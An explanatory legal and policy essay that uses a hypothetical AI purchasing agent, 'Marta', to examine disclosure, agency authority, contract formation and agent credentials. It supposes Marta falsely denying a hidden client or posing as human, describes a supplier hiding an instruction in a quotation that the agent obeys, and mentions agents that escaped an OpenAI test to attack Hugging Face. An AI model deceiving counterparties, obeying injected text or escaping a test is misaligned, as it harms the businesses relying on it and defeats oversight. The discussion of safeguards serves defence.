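Even when a company may lawfully keep its client secret, its AI agent can falsely deny that there is a client without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose a sourcing company runs Marta and orders the castings in its own name, secretly for the pump maker. The pump maker once left one of the foundry's invoices unpaid and knows the foundry would refuse its business. If the sales manager never asks about a client, the contract probably stands. If she asks and Marta replies "I can't discuss our clients", it probably still stands, because she now has reason to suspect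 there is one. But if Marta replies "We are buying for ourselves", the foundry can cancel. A language model might give either answer, so the sourcing company should decide what Marta will say before letting it write to anyone.

### When the agent can't be sued

Without the sourcing company, only the pump maker and its software are left. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and under its control. Marta is not a legal person, can't agree to anything in this sense and has no money.

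This removes most of the pressure that makes the rules work, because Marta has no liability to escape by naming the pump maker. The foundry loses its second debtor and the warranty of authority, which lets a third party sue an agent who claimed more authority than she had. Riedl and Desai also point out that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties that software doesn't.

A court would probably treat Marta as the pump maker's tool, which would make the pump maker the buyer. This works well once the foundry knows who was using the tool. But if Marta writes from a neutral address and never names a company, the foundry has a contract with someone it can't identify. It will usually learn the name eventually from the invoice and delivery address, but by then it may have reserved furnace time or made the moulds.

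This gives the Commission a better argument than its own for being stricter with AI agents than with human brokers, because a broker who hides her client is usually liable herself, while software never is.

The same reasoning supports a narrower rule than the Commission's. The foundry needs the name of a company that accepts liability for the order and can pay, but that company doesn't have to be the one that will use the castings. A pump maker that wants to keep a new product secret could buy through a named sourcing company, as it could before AI. The rule would exclude only agents with no identifiable company behind them.

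### Contracts that no person reads

Marta's lack of legal personality doesn't prevent a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model statute, addresses this. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that somebody uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review, which describes Marta well.

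The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* has two main rules on forming contracts. Two programs dealing with each other can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person, including one acting for her employer. The drafters explain that the intention a contract requires comes from the way people program and use the machine.

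The second rule gives one example of how such a contract can arise, in which a person knows, or has reason to know, that her action will lead the program to complete the transaction. The statute does not make this a condition. If the sales manager replies "Agreed" to Marta while believing that Marta is human, the natural reading is that the foundry has a contract.

At the international level, UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide, and four of its articles matter here:

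- Under article 5, nobody can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it.
- Article 7 attributes what a system does to the party the companies have agreed on or, failing that, to whoever uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result doesn't change this.
- Article 8, which is optional, stops a company from relying on an action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the company knew or should have known that the other side didn't expect it.
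- Article 9 leaves in place any other law that requires disclosure about an automated system.

The drafters considered writing their own disclosure duty. According to the guide, the information they discussed included the identity of the company deploying the system and a notice to people that they were dealing with such a system. They decided against the duty because they did not want separate contract laws for humans and machines. Article 9 therefore does not require Marta to identify itself. If another law does, Article 9 does not protect the pump maker from it and leaves the consequences of silence to that law.

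That decision fits the responsible-party view well, but electronic contract law treats machines differently in one respect. The UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracting has a special rule for people who make an input error, such as a typing mistake, while dealing with an automated system. American law has a similar rule. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that individuals can sometimes cancel an automated transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error.

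Suppose the sales manager types 14 euros instead of 41 and Marta accepts at once. Depending on the country and on whether the rule protects someone acting for her employer, the manager might have a remedy that she would not have against a human buyer. But she won't think of using it if she believes Marta is human. This exception is fairly small, but it counts against the view that being AI never matters legally.

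### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case on a company's responsibility for what its AI tells people is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. This was wrong, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

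Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an email to other legal scholars, Low (2024) picked out the paragraph of the tribunal's decision that rejects this argument. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website.

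*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development, because earlier cases had dealt with liability for automated tools that followed pre-programmed rules.

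The case supports the view that responsibility matters most, because Moffatt only needed a company he could hold to what the chatbot said. If Marta falsely tells the foundry that the pump maker's engineers have approved an alloy, the pump maker would likewise struggle to blame the software.

The case is weak evidence about concealment, however. Moffatt was using a chatbot on the airline's own website, so he knew whose it was. He was also a consumer with a small claim, and a foundry negotiating at arm's length with another business would probably find it harder to prove that it was owed a duty of care or that its reliance was reasonable. The tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts.

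### When silence misleads

So far, the responsible-party view has relied on the pump maker being free to say nothing about AI. General contract law mostly allows this, because parties to a bargain may keep useful facts to themselves. In American law, there are four main situations in which silence counts as a misrepresentation:

- The party said something earlier that will mislead unless it adds a correction.
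- It knows that the other side is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal, and staying silent would be a failure of good faith and fair dealing.
- It knows that the other side is mistaken about what a document says or does.
- The two have a relationship of trust.

A buyer and a new supplier rarely have a relationship of trust, and the castings order can be clear about price and quantity, so the first two situations remain.

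The signature "Marta, Purchasing" might count as an earlier statement that needs correcting. The Colorado Supreme Court accepts that conduct can mislead as well as words, but the majority required the conduct to be definite and specific, and not equally consistent with good faith. A vendor would argue that companies routinely give software human first names. That is a decent defense of the name alone, but it would not cover a remark that Marta had been off sick. If the sales manager asks whether she is writing to a person and Marta says yes, the pump maker has made a false statement, and the rules on silence no longer matter.

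Marta being human is probably not a basic assumption of the deal. Such assumptions usually concern the goods, such as whether they exist or what they are made of. The foundry will deliver the same castings for the same price whoever wrote the emails.

A false statement usually has to be material as well. Under the Colorado court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it when deciding what to do. The sales manager can say that she would have revealed less about her priorities or asked for written confirmation. That is a real loss, but it concerns how she would have bargained, and parties often hide things that would change the other side's tactics. To recover money, she would also have to prove that she would have got a better deal, which is hard.

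The company's identity easily passes the same test when the foundry gives 60 days' credit, because a reasonable supplier would want to know whether the buyer pays its bills. But materiality alone doesn't create a duty to disclose. In the Colorado case, Tracker's identity mattered a great deal to Rocky Mountain, and silence about it was still lawful.

Whether an agent is an AI could be material to some business deals. If a company buys advice because it wants an experienced person's judgement, it matters whether the advice came from a person. The foundry could also make this material by announcing that it accepts orders only from human buyers. A pump maker that knew this and let Marta pose as a human would be in a much weaker position. In an ordinary order for castings, though, a court would probably find that whether the buyer was an AI was not material.

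### The order that exceeded every limit

The agent's authority matters much more legally than whether it is AI. Suppose American law governs the order and Marta is negotiating for the pump maker from the company's email domain. Marta's limits are still 5,000 castings, 40 euros each and 200,000 euros in all. The sales manager offers 5,200 castings, which would fill a production run, at 41 euros each, and Marta accepts.

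The order comes to 213,200 euros, 13,200 above the limit. Of that excess, 8,000 euros is for the 200 extra castings at the maximum price, and 5,200 is for the extra euro on each of the 5,200 castings. Does the pump maker have to pay?

An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants it to act that way. This includes implied authority to fill gaps. In Riedl and Desai's example, someone told to send a document by overnight mail can choose the courier. But implied authority can't override an explicit number, so Marta had no actual authority for this order. Marta might have had it if the pump maker had only said to "aim for about 40 euros".

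Apparent authority exists if the foundry reasonably believes that Marta is authorised because of something the pump maker has said or done. The company's email domain, the job title in the signature and the standard order form all support that belief. The price is close to the market price and the quantity is only 4% above the original enquiry, so neither gives the foundry reason to doubt it. The pump maker is probably bound, despite its private limits.

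Hiding its name would not help the principal either. Under the American Law Institute's section 2.06(2), an undisclosed principal can't rely on secret instructions that give an agent less authority than a third party would reasonably expect.

If the court regards Marta as a tool rather than an agent, the pump maker is still bound, for the simpler reason that it accepted the offer itself, using software it had set up badly. It could try to plead mistake, but the sales manager had no reason to notice one.

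There is an economic argument for this result. The economist Rasmusen (2004) argues that courts should decide which of an agent's contracts bind the principal by asking who could have avoided the problem most cheaply. Here that is clearly the pump maker. It could have had ordinary software block any order above 200,000 euros, while the foundry could not see that there was a limit.

Even without apparent authority, the pump maker could become bound by ratifying the deal, which means approving it afterwards. It could do this by telling the foundry to go ahead, or by keeping and using the castings once it knew the terms. It could not ratify only the part it liked, such as 5,000 castings at 40 euros.

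Automation makes it harder to tell whether a company has ratified a purchase. Suppose a warehouse system records the castings as received and accounting software pays the invoice before anybody sees the price. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the material facts, which no employee had. But the customer has taken the goods and paid in full, so the foundry would reasonably conclude that the customer approved the purchase.

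The pump maker would also find it hard to get the money back from its bank. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that even an unauthorised commercial payment order generally binds the customer if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith.

Disclosure would have changed the result only if it concerned Marta's authority:

| What the pump maker had told the foundry | Does it probably owe 213,200 euros? |
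|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its name and Marta's job title | Yes |
| Marta is an AI agent | Yes, although a court might expect slightly more caution from the foundry |
| A manager must sign any order above 200,000 euros | No, unless it ratifies the order |
| A manager must sign any order above 250,000 euros | Yes |

In the third case, the sales manager would have known the order needed a signature and could have asked for one before starting production. That would have spared the pump maker an unwanted order and the foundry a dispute.

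In the last row, the pump maker hides its real limit behind a higher round figure, which gives Marta apparent authority for anything up to 250,000 euros. Even the accurate figure would not fully protect the pump maker. An order for 4,800 castings at 41 euros comes to 196,800 euros, which is within that limit, so the pump maker would be bound even though the price was too high. Companies that want to disclose a ceiling without revealing their bargaining position therefore need to enforce the price limit inside their own systems.

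Disclosing an agent's authority therefore seems to be more self-protection than a favour to the counterparty. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that providers consider action logs and protocols for telling third parties how far an agent's authority goes. Goodwin advises providers to define amounts, categories and timing precisely and to record what the user authorised. Both mainly discuss consumer purchases, but their advice applies at least as well to an order of this size.

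### Is the existing law enough?

Riedl and Desai accept much of the responsible-party view but think that AI developers have neglected the third party. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, mainly with the user in mind. But agency law always involves a third party on the other side of the deal, who needs to know whom she is dealing with. Riedl and Desai call this the disclosure problem.

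They expect existing payment systems to solve much of the problem. A seller's software already asks for a card or account before completing a sale, and a bank backs the payment. But before payment, an agent can negotiate or make promises without identifying anyone. A malicious principal could use such an agent to make risky deals and then back out of the ones that went badly. Their example is restaurant reservation bots, which book tables to resell and leave the restaurant with an empty table if nobody buys.

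The castings order falls into that gap because the foundry sells on invoice, with no card company to guarantee payment, and does a good deal of work before it is paid anything. Payment systems therefore protect it much less than they protect an online shop.

Riedl and Desai propose training agents to be honest, which they say would seem to require an agent to present itself truthfully as AI and to identify its principal. But they present this as good practice that might reduce developers' liability, and leave open whether the law requires anyone to tell the third party. Training can't fully replace a legal duty, because a pump maker that wants anonymity can instruct its agent to withhold the company's name, or choose a model that will do so.

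The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, is more pessimistic about existing law. Its 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure—and the Courts Are Coming* (summarised by Vaughn (2026) in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*), argues that consent, disclosure and click-to-accept terms were designed for human readers. Ratification could bind companies to deals outside the limits they intended, and it may be hard to prove what an agent agreed to. A flaw repeated across millions of transactions could lead to mass litigation.

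The Association sells arbitration and already offers an AI arbitrator, so it would benefit if companies shared its worries. Its claim that existing law doesn't fit is also too broad, because section 14 handles contract formation quite well. The point about scale is stronger. A human buyer who misreads her limit makes one bad deal before somebody notices. If Marta made the same 13,200-euro error with 300 suppliers in a morning, the pump maker would be overcommitted by 3.96 million euros, and apparent authority might well bind it to every order. The law would still settle correctly who has to pay each foundry, but some of the 300 might not get their money.

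Russia may soon write something like the responsible-party view into its rules. On 27 November 2026, the newspaper Kommersant reported on the economy ministry's draft strategy for digital platforms, which covers deals that AI agents make for users without the users' involvement. The government would set rules for identifying the program, its operator and the person it acts for, and would divide liability for any damage. It would first test these rules in an experimental legal regime.

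Kommersant mentions no duty to tell the other side that it is dealing with AI. Identifying the program could inform the seller, but only if the seller receives the information, and Kommersant doesn't specify who would. A week later, Kommersant reported, an association of Russian online sellers asked the prime minister for rules defining how agents conclude deals, the limits of their authority and who is liable. It also wanted agents to disclose commercial interests behind their recommendations. The reported requests did not include a notice that the buyer is a machine.

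## The view that agents need credentials that machines can check

People who hold the credential view think the foundry should be able to check what an agent says about itself before relying on it. Otherwise, an impostor who wants 5,000 castings on 60 days' credit could simply open an email by claiming to be an AI agent buying them for the pump maker, a statement that would satisfy the European Commission if it were true.

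Even a true sentence easily gets lost. The sales manager may forward Marta's specification to production planning without the first email, or copy the price and quantity into an order system that has no field for who wrote the message. The sentence is also of little use to software, because the foundry's sales agent can read it but can't tell whether it is true, and an ordinary order system can't read it.

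Most supporters of signed credentials agree with the responsible-party view about what matters legally. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation behind an international system of company identifiers, accepts that existing law can decide who is liable for an agent, but argues that companies lack a practical way to prove an agent's authority. GLEIF would gain if companies used its identifiers for this purpose.

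Email already provides a partial check. Many companies' mail servers sign outgoing messages, so the foundry's server can confirm that an email came from the pump maker's domain. This catches an impostor who forges the pump maker's address, but not one who has registered a very similar domain name. It also doesn't show whether Marta is authorized to order anything.

### From IDs to mandates

The idea goes back at least to 2024. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Alan Chan and co-authors considered three ways to keep track of agents: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and a different group of co-authors, developed the first of these later that year. Each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, would have its own ID. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the ID to look up facts about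 it, such as its safety certificates. The paper modelled this on the aircraft industry, where each Boeing 747 has its own record but also shares facts with every other 747.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) object that such an identifier shows only that an agent took part. This is a little harsh, because an ID could also include a contact. But the foundry would still need to know whether the pump maker had authorised this order, and more recent designs focus on that.

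Payment companies have built the most since then. According to GLEIF, Visa and Mastercard have processed live transactions initiated by agents since December 2025. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol in 2025, mainly for consumers buying from merchants. Software companies such as Microsoft also sell tools that give agents identities inside a single organisation.

Existing credentials work less well for a sale on invoice between two strangers. GLEIF's proposed "Agent Mandate Credential" comes fairly close to what the castings order needs, but nobody has yet defined its exact data format.

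### How Marta would prove its authority

GLEIF's proposal relies on digital signatures. Marta's system keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If somebody later changes the price in the message from 39 to 49 euros, the check fails.

GLEIF describes a finance chief who authorises an agent to move money. Applied to the castings, the process would go roughly like this:

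1. The pump maker proves which company it is. It has a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an international code for organisations, and obtains a digital credential for it from an issuer in GLEIF's system.
2. The head of purchasing receives a credential that confirms her role at the pump maker.
3. She signs a credential for Marta. It contains Marta's public key, limits and expiry date.
4. Marta signs its request for a quote and sends the whole chain of credentials with it.
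5. The foundry's system checks each signature, looks up whether anybody has revoked a credential and, once there is an order, compares it with the limits.
6. Marta signs a narrower credential for the logistics company's agent, which books the freight.

The two agents' credentials might contain these fields:

| Field | Marta | Freight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The pump maker and its LEI | The pump maker, for this booking only |
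| Signed by | The head of purchasing | Marta |
| Holder | An AI agent with this public key | The logistics company's AI agent with this public key |
| Permitted actions | Request quotes, negotiate and order castings, arrange freight | Book one collection from the foundry |
| Counterparties | Foundries in the EU | The foundry and licensed hauliers |
| Spending limit | 200,000 euros in total | 2,000 euros |
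| Valid | 1 March to 30 April | 14 to 18 April |
| May delegate | Freight only | No |
| Where to check revocation | The pump maker's status list | The same list |

The "Holder" field identifies Marta as an AI to the foundry's software, but the sales manager may never see it. The credential therefore doesn't replace the visible notice that Article 50 requires.

GLEIF has not decided whether an agent should be able to pass its mandate on to another agent or whether each agent in a chain needs its own credential from a person. Its planned pilot for supplier payments excludes chains of agents.

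Blycha and colleagues go further. In their design, an agent that creates a sub-agent gives it a credential that grants no more authority than the first agent has, and revoking the first agent's authority also stops the sub-agent. The freight agent is a harder case because Marta did not create it. It belongs to a logistics company and probably works for many other customers on the same day. It would need one credential from that company to show who runs it and another from Marta to show what it may do for the pump maker.

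That would be useful at the foundry's gate, where a thief who knows about the shipment could send his own lorry a few hours early. If the dispatch clerk can trace a driver's booking back to the pump maker, she has a good reason to refuse any driver without such a booking. The "May delegate" field would also expose a logistics company that quietly passed the job to someone else's agent, but only if the clerk or her software checks it.

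### What each check proves

A green tick on the sales manager's screen could easily give her too much confidence, because each check proves something quite narrow.

| Check | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the message | Somebody or something with access to Marta's key signed this text | That the text is true |
| Chain back to the company | An officer of the pump maker gave Marta this mandate | That the pump maker can pay |
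| Dates and revocation | The mandate was in force at the last update | That nobody has withdrawn it since |
| Scope | This order fits within the limits | That Marta has not spent the same money elsewhere |
| Freight agent's credential | Marta passed on part of its mandate | That the lorry driver is competent or insured |

The scope check would have stopped the order for 213,200 euros but not the one for 4,800 castings at 41 euros each, because the pump maker has left its price limit out of the credential to hide it from the foundry.

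The check also wouldn't catch an agent that places the same order more than once. Suppose Marta malfunctions and orders 5,000 castings at 39 euros each from three different foundries. Each order costs 195,000 euros, so each foundry's check succeeds. The pump maker would probably have to honour all three orders, for a total of 585,000 euros, because each foundry relied on a mandate that one of the pump maker's officers had signed.

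GLEIF explains this by separating the text of a mandate, which is fixed at signing, from its current state, such as how much of a limit the agent has used. Card networks check available funds at each purchase, but when an agent pays over an open network, no single intermediary tracks how much authority it has left. The pump maker could track this itself and give foundries a yes or no when they ask whether an order still fits. This service would protect the pump maker more than the foundries, so the pump maker should pay for it.

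Revocation has a similar weakness, because a system that keeps a copy of the revocation list may miss a recent change. GLEIF estimates that checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the verifier has recent copies of everything, and several seconds if it has to fetch everything afresh. For 28 million consumer purchases a day, the faster check would need less than one server working full-time, while the slower one would need thousands. Payment companies therefore have to accept slightly old information. A foundry that takes a few dozen orders a week can wait several seconds and should always fetch the latest status for a large order.

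### Stolen keys and manipulated agents

A thief who copies Marta's private key can sign orders that pass every check until the pump maker notices and revokes the credential. Relying on email is usually riskier, because somebody who breaks into a buyer's account can pose as her for any purchase at any price. Marta's key is good only for castings, up to 200,000 euros, until the end of April.

In a more likely attack, a dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a quotation, and Marta's language model follows it and agrees to 60 euros a casting. The supplier doesn't need to steal the key, because the acceptance carries a genuine signature.

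The security company Terminal 3, whose design GLEIF describes, deals with this by keeping the key away from the model. Any model can do the planning, but the system treats it as untrusted. A separate program in protected hardware holds the key and signs only what fixed rules allow. At the pump maker, this program would not sign for 60 euros because the limit is 40, but it would still sign if the supplier had tricked Marta into paying 40 when 38 was available.

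Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, think keys are too weak a basis for identity. A key proves that someone holds it, but not who operates the agent or whether the agent is running the program its owner approved. Their example is also a purchase, in which a user's agent buys a laptop from a merchant's agent.

Their system first checks the owner's biometric features, such as a face or fingerprint, before the agent will work. It records the link between owner and agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. The agent then proves that the registered program ran, using a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't reveal the underlying data. The team built a prototype and reports that others can verify these proofs within milliseconds.

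This would stop a thief who attached Marta's key to different software, but not the hidden instruction in the quotation, because the approved program can run exactly as registered and still be misled by text designed to mislead it. Biometric checks also suit a person with her own agent better than a purchasing department, where several people may share an agent and the person who set it up may leave.

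### Can a credential keep secrets?

The obvious commercial objection is that a credential showing Marta's order limit would give away the pump maker's highest price.

Cryptography can largely solve this. Lin and colleagues explain that the holder of a digital credential can prove a fact, such as being over 18, without showing the personal data behind it. Marta could likewise prove that it may place an order for 195,000 euros without showing the limit. In the design by Blycha and colleagues, a company can prove to a counterparty that an agent has a binding mandate without disclosing the mandate's contents.

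But the foundry could learn the limit by asking Marta to prove its authority for an order at 39 euros, then 40, then 41, until the proof fails. Marta should therefore prove its authority only for the final order, after the two sides have agreed on a price. Before that, the foundry needs to know only that Marta works for the pump maker and may negotiate.

Checking credentials can also reveal business information. If the foundry looks up Marta's status on the pump maker's server, the pump maker learns that the foundry is seriously considering the order. A public register could show competitors that the pump maker had just set up an agent to buy a new kind of casting. This risk is particularly high with Binding Agent ID, because anyone can look up its links between owners and agents, although the owner's legal name may stay hidden. Blycha and colleagues would keep names out of the public record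 and show the full history only to the parties involved.

A buyer that wants to stay anonymous could still use a sourcing company, which would sign Marta's credential in its own name. Here the credential view allows more commercial secrecy than the Commission's Guidelines, at least if the agent may name the sourcing company as the party it acts for.

### How the other designs compare

The main designs use similar cryptography but prove different things. A foundry might want several of them at once.

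*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and co-authors, builds on OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with" buttons. The proposed system uses three signed records, called tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token links them and states what the agent may do. Many companies already run login systems of this kind, which makes the idea fairly easy to adopt. The paper also considers freestanding credentials because, as GLEIF summarises it, an agent using OpenID Connect could need a separate sign-in for each service and depend on one provider to vouch for it. The foundry, which has never dealt with the pump maker, may have no reason to trust the pump maker's login provider.

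Signed web requests solve the narrower problem of confirming who operates an agent. Browsers and other programs identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the user-agent string, which anybody can set to anything. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, have been working on a replacement called Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator publishes a public key on the operator's own domain, and the agent signs each request it sends to a website. The website then checks the signature against the key.

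That would help if Marta used the foundry's ordering website instead of email. But if a vendor runs Marta for fifty customers, the signature may identify only the vendor. The signature also applies to a single web request, so it isn't automatically saved with the order in the foundry's records.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol comes closer to proving what the principal wanted. The user signs a "mandate", which either approves a particular purchase or sets rules under which the agent may buy later. The law firm Linklaters describes these mandates as a technical way for a merchant to prove authorisation when the cardholder didn't initiate the payment herself. They would be good evidence in a dispute about Marta's instructions. But the protocol covers payments, and the foundry starts work at least 60 days before the pump maker pays anything.

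The EU's business wallets could give companies an identity that works across the single market. A wallet would hold a company's official credentials and present them to other companies and authorities. In September 2026, GLEIF said the framework was still under development. On 27 February, the WE BUILD consortium, whose members include Bosch, Ericsson and Visa Europe, proposed extending the framework to AI agents but did not set out a technical design. The wallets can work alongside GLEIF's system, since a company can include its LEI as an optional attribute.

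These projects also differ on whether an agent needs an identity of its own. A draft at the IETF, as GLEIF summarises it, would treat agents as separate actors with their own identities and credentials. GLEIF is more sceptical, because agents combine models, tools and sub-agents that change all the time. If the pump maker replaces Marta's language model, it is hard to say whether Marta is still the same agent. GLEIF thinks it may be enough to control who gives the agent its authority and what that authority covers.

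GLEIF is probably right in the foundry's case. The sales manager needs to know that the pump maker stands behind the order, and she can't do much with a model's version number. Someone who later investigates why Marta ordered from three foundries would want the version number, but the pump maker can keep it in its own logs.

### What it would cost the foundry

A credential is of little use unless the other side can read it, and the foundry may have twenty employees and no software developer. GLEIF acknowledges that its model can't scale without a standard way to present and check credentials. It focuses on payment companies, which can spread the cost over millions of transactions. It also concedes that small and medium-sized companies can't realistically run their own systems for checking each transaction against current rules.

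The check takes a few seconds of computing, which is trivial for an order of 5,000 castings. The expense is in connecting it to the foundry's email and order system. The foundry's bank or accounting software provider could probably supply that connection for less than the foundry would spend building it. A checking page on the pump maker's own website would be cheaper still but almost worthless, because an impostor could build one too.

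Large buyers might also push the cost of credentials onto their suppliers. A company with Walmart's bargaining power could require every supplier's sales agent to carry a particular issuer's credential, and a small foundry with four large customers might have to pay for four. It would be fairer if whoever sends an agent paid for its credential and anyone could check it for free. The foundry could then ignore credentials on a 300-euro order but require one before lending a stranger 195,000 euros.

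### The AI AGENT Act

If credentials are voluntary, an impostor won't present one, and a foundry that needs the work may deal with it anyway. Some supporters therefore want to make registration compulsory.

The main American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051). Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described it as pending there. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

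The bill is mainly about consumers and competition. Large online platforms would have to let users send AI agents of their choice to shop, post or manage accounts for them. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation.

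The U.S. Senate discussion draft that Warner released on 29 June, three weeks before he introduced the bill, shows how the register might work:

- It covers agents that use consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States.
- The FTC may let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certification body must then evaluate the registration within 180 days.
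- The FTC can remove providers that break the rules, and platforms can refuse agents whose providers have not registered.
- An agent may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express, specific and revocable permission.

The draft does not cover the castings order because the foundry is not a platform with 50 million customers. It might apply if the pump maker bought work gloves through an online marketplace that large, and a company that runs its own agent would count as a provider. But even this is uncertain, because the draft describes the user's right to send an agent as an "individual's" right, which may not extend to companies.

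The rule on delegating authority would be the most useful one for Marta. The pump maker would have to agree before its delivery address went to another company's agent. But the rule protects the agent's user, and the draft doesn't also require anyone to tell the seller that another agent has taken over.

Registration would also prove less than it might seem to. If a provider had vouched for itself, its entry might rest only on its own word until the evaluation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent legally binds its user, so a website could know that an agent was registered and authorised and still face a dispute about the purchase. It also notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, which could let some agents avoid the register.

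Warner presented the bill partly as a response to an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. A register would have done little to stop that attack, because agents can break into a system without being registered.

### NIST's part

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was working on agent identity before Warner's bill. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could use existing standards to identify software and AI agents and control what they may do. The paper invites comments on a possible project, so it isn't binding.

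The U.S. Senate's draft bill would give NIST 180 days to identify suitable open standards, or to write model ones if none existed. The standards would have to cover limited, revocable credentials for delegation, checks of an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation, and auditable records. The foundry needs all of these except the registration check, so a standard written for consumer shopping could also help business purchases that the bill doesn't cover.

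### Registering every agent

Blycha and colleagues want to go much further than the Senate bill. Their November 2026 paper proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", in which every AI agent that does anything consequential would have an entry in a register. The entry would tie the agent to an identified person or company and to the documents that set its authority. Participating companies would refuse to deal with agents that had no valid entry, so the foundry's software would reject Marta's first message unless the pump maker had registered the agent.

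They compare this with companies, cars and ships, which also have to be registered before they can trade, use public roads or sail abroad. Registration means there is somebody to hold responsible after an accident, even though it doesn't prevent every one. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a car is expensive, lasts for years and has a number plate that a police officer can read, while a company can start a thousand agents and delete them within hours. Blycha and colleagues deal with this by listing sub-agents under the agent that created them, so that each remains traceable after it is deleted.

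No government has adopted the architecture, and there is no evidence yet that it would reduce harm. The team is running a simulation of how harm changes as the share of registered agents rises, and will publish the results separately. It expects the benefit to grow with that share, so the first companies to join would take on the burden while most agents were still unregistered.

Blycha and colleagues describe a less strict proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, with three levels of registration. The most basic gives an agent a number. The next records its function, its permissions and the company responsible, and offers legal protections as an incentive to register. The highest adds a surety bond, which is money set aside to pay claims. A bond would give the foundry some assurance of getting paid, which none of the credentials above provides.

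Compulsory registration gives a lot of power to whoever runs the register. If no foundry may deal with an unregistered agent, a registrar can stop a company from buying through agents by delaying or refusing its entry. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) thinks the US Senate bill's registration requirement may assume a more independent FTC than now exists, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the President may fire the heads of independent agencies. She also doubts that the technology is ready, because there is still no reliable way to record why an agent did what it did. A registrar would need such records to decide fairly whether to remove someone.

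Private registrars have their own conflicts of interest. The Senate draft would exclude certification bodies that a single agent provider or large platform owns, controls or mostly funds. Blycha and colleagues want the registry to be independent of every company that operates agents. But their system relies on two protocols developed by a company called Nooriam, which also maintains the specifications for now. They suggest an independent standards body could take over that role later.

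For purchases like the castings, a register of every agent seems excessive. The foundry needs to connect Marta to a company, and companies are already on public registers. If the pump maker can prove its own identity and sign Marta's mandate, nobody else has to approve Marta. The foundry could refuse credit to any agent whose mandate it can't trace to a real company, as a careful supplier might already refuse an unknown buyer who won't give a company registration number.

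## The view that banning deception and leaving the rest to contract is enough

A foundry can already refuse credit to an untraceable agent, because it is free to choose its customers. Supporters of the fourth view think that this freedom, together with the law against lying, gives businesses nearly all the protection they need. The sales manager can ask Marta whether it is software. The foundry can insist on disclosure in its contracts, or sell its castings to someone else. If Marta lies about something that matters, the law of misrepresentation already gives the foundry a remedy.

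People who hold this view therefore oppose a general duty for agents to say that they are AI. American law is largely consistent with this view when both sides are businesses, though several states have stricter rules when one side is a consumer.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

A general law has to require everyone to disclose the same facts, and they may be the wrong ones. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, Marta would tell the foundry that it is AI and works for the pump maker. But the dispute over the 213,200-euro order was about how much Marta could spend, which the Guidelines don't cover. A foundry negotiating its own clause could ask for the signing limit and skip the AI label. An engineering consultancy that gives each potential client a free hour of advice might ask for the AI label instead, because it would rather not spend that hour on software.

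Disclosure can also cost the buyer money. Suppose Marta would normally settle at 39 euros a casting. A sales manager who knows she is dealing with software may guess that it has a fixed ceiling, accepts anything below it and doesn't mind a stubborn supplier. She could start at 43 euros and come down 50 cents at a time until Marta agrees at 40, which adds 5,000 euros to the order. A well-designed agent wouldn't accept the first offer within its limits, so the pump maker could avoid some of this loss. But a dishonest supplier who knows the buyer is software also knows that it may be worth hiding instructions in a quotation, which would be pointless if a human buyer were going to read it.

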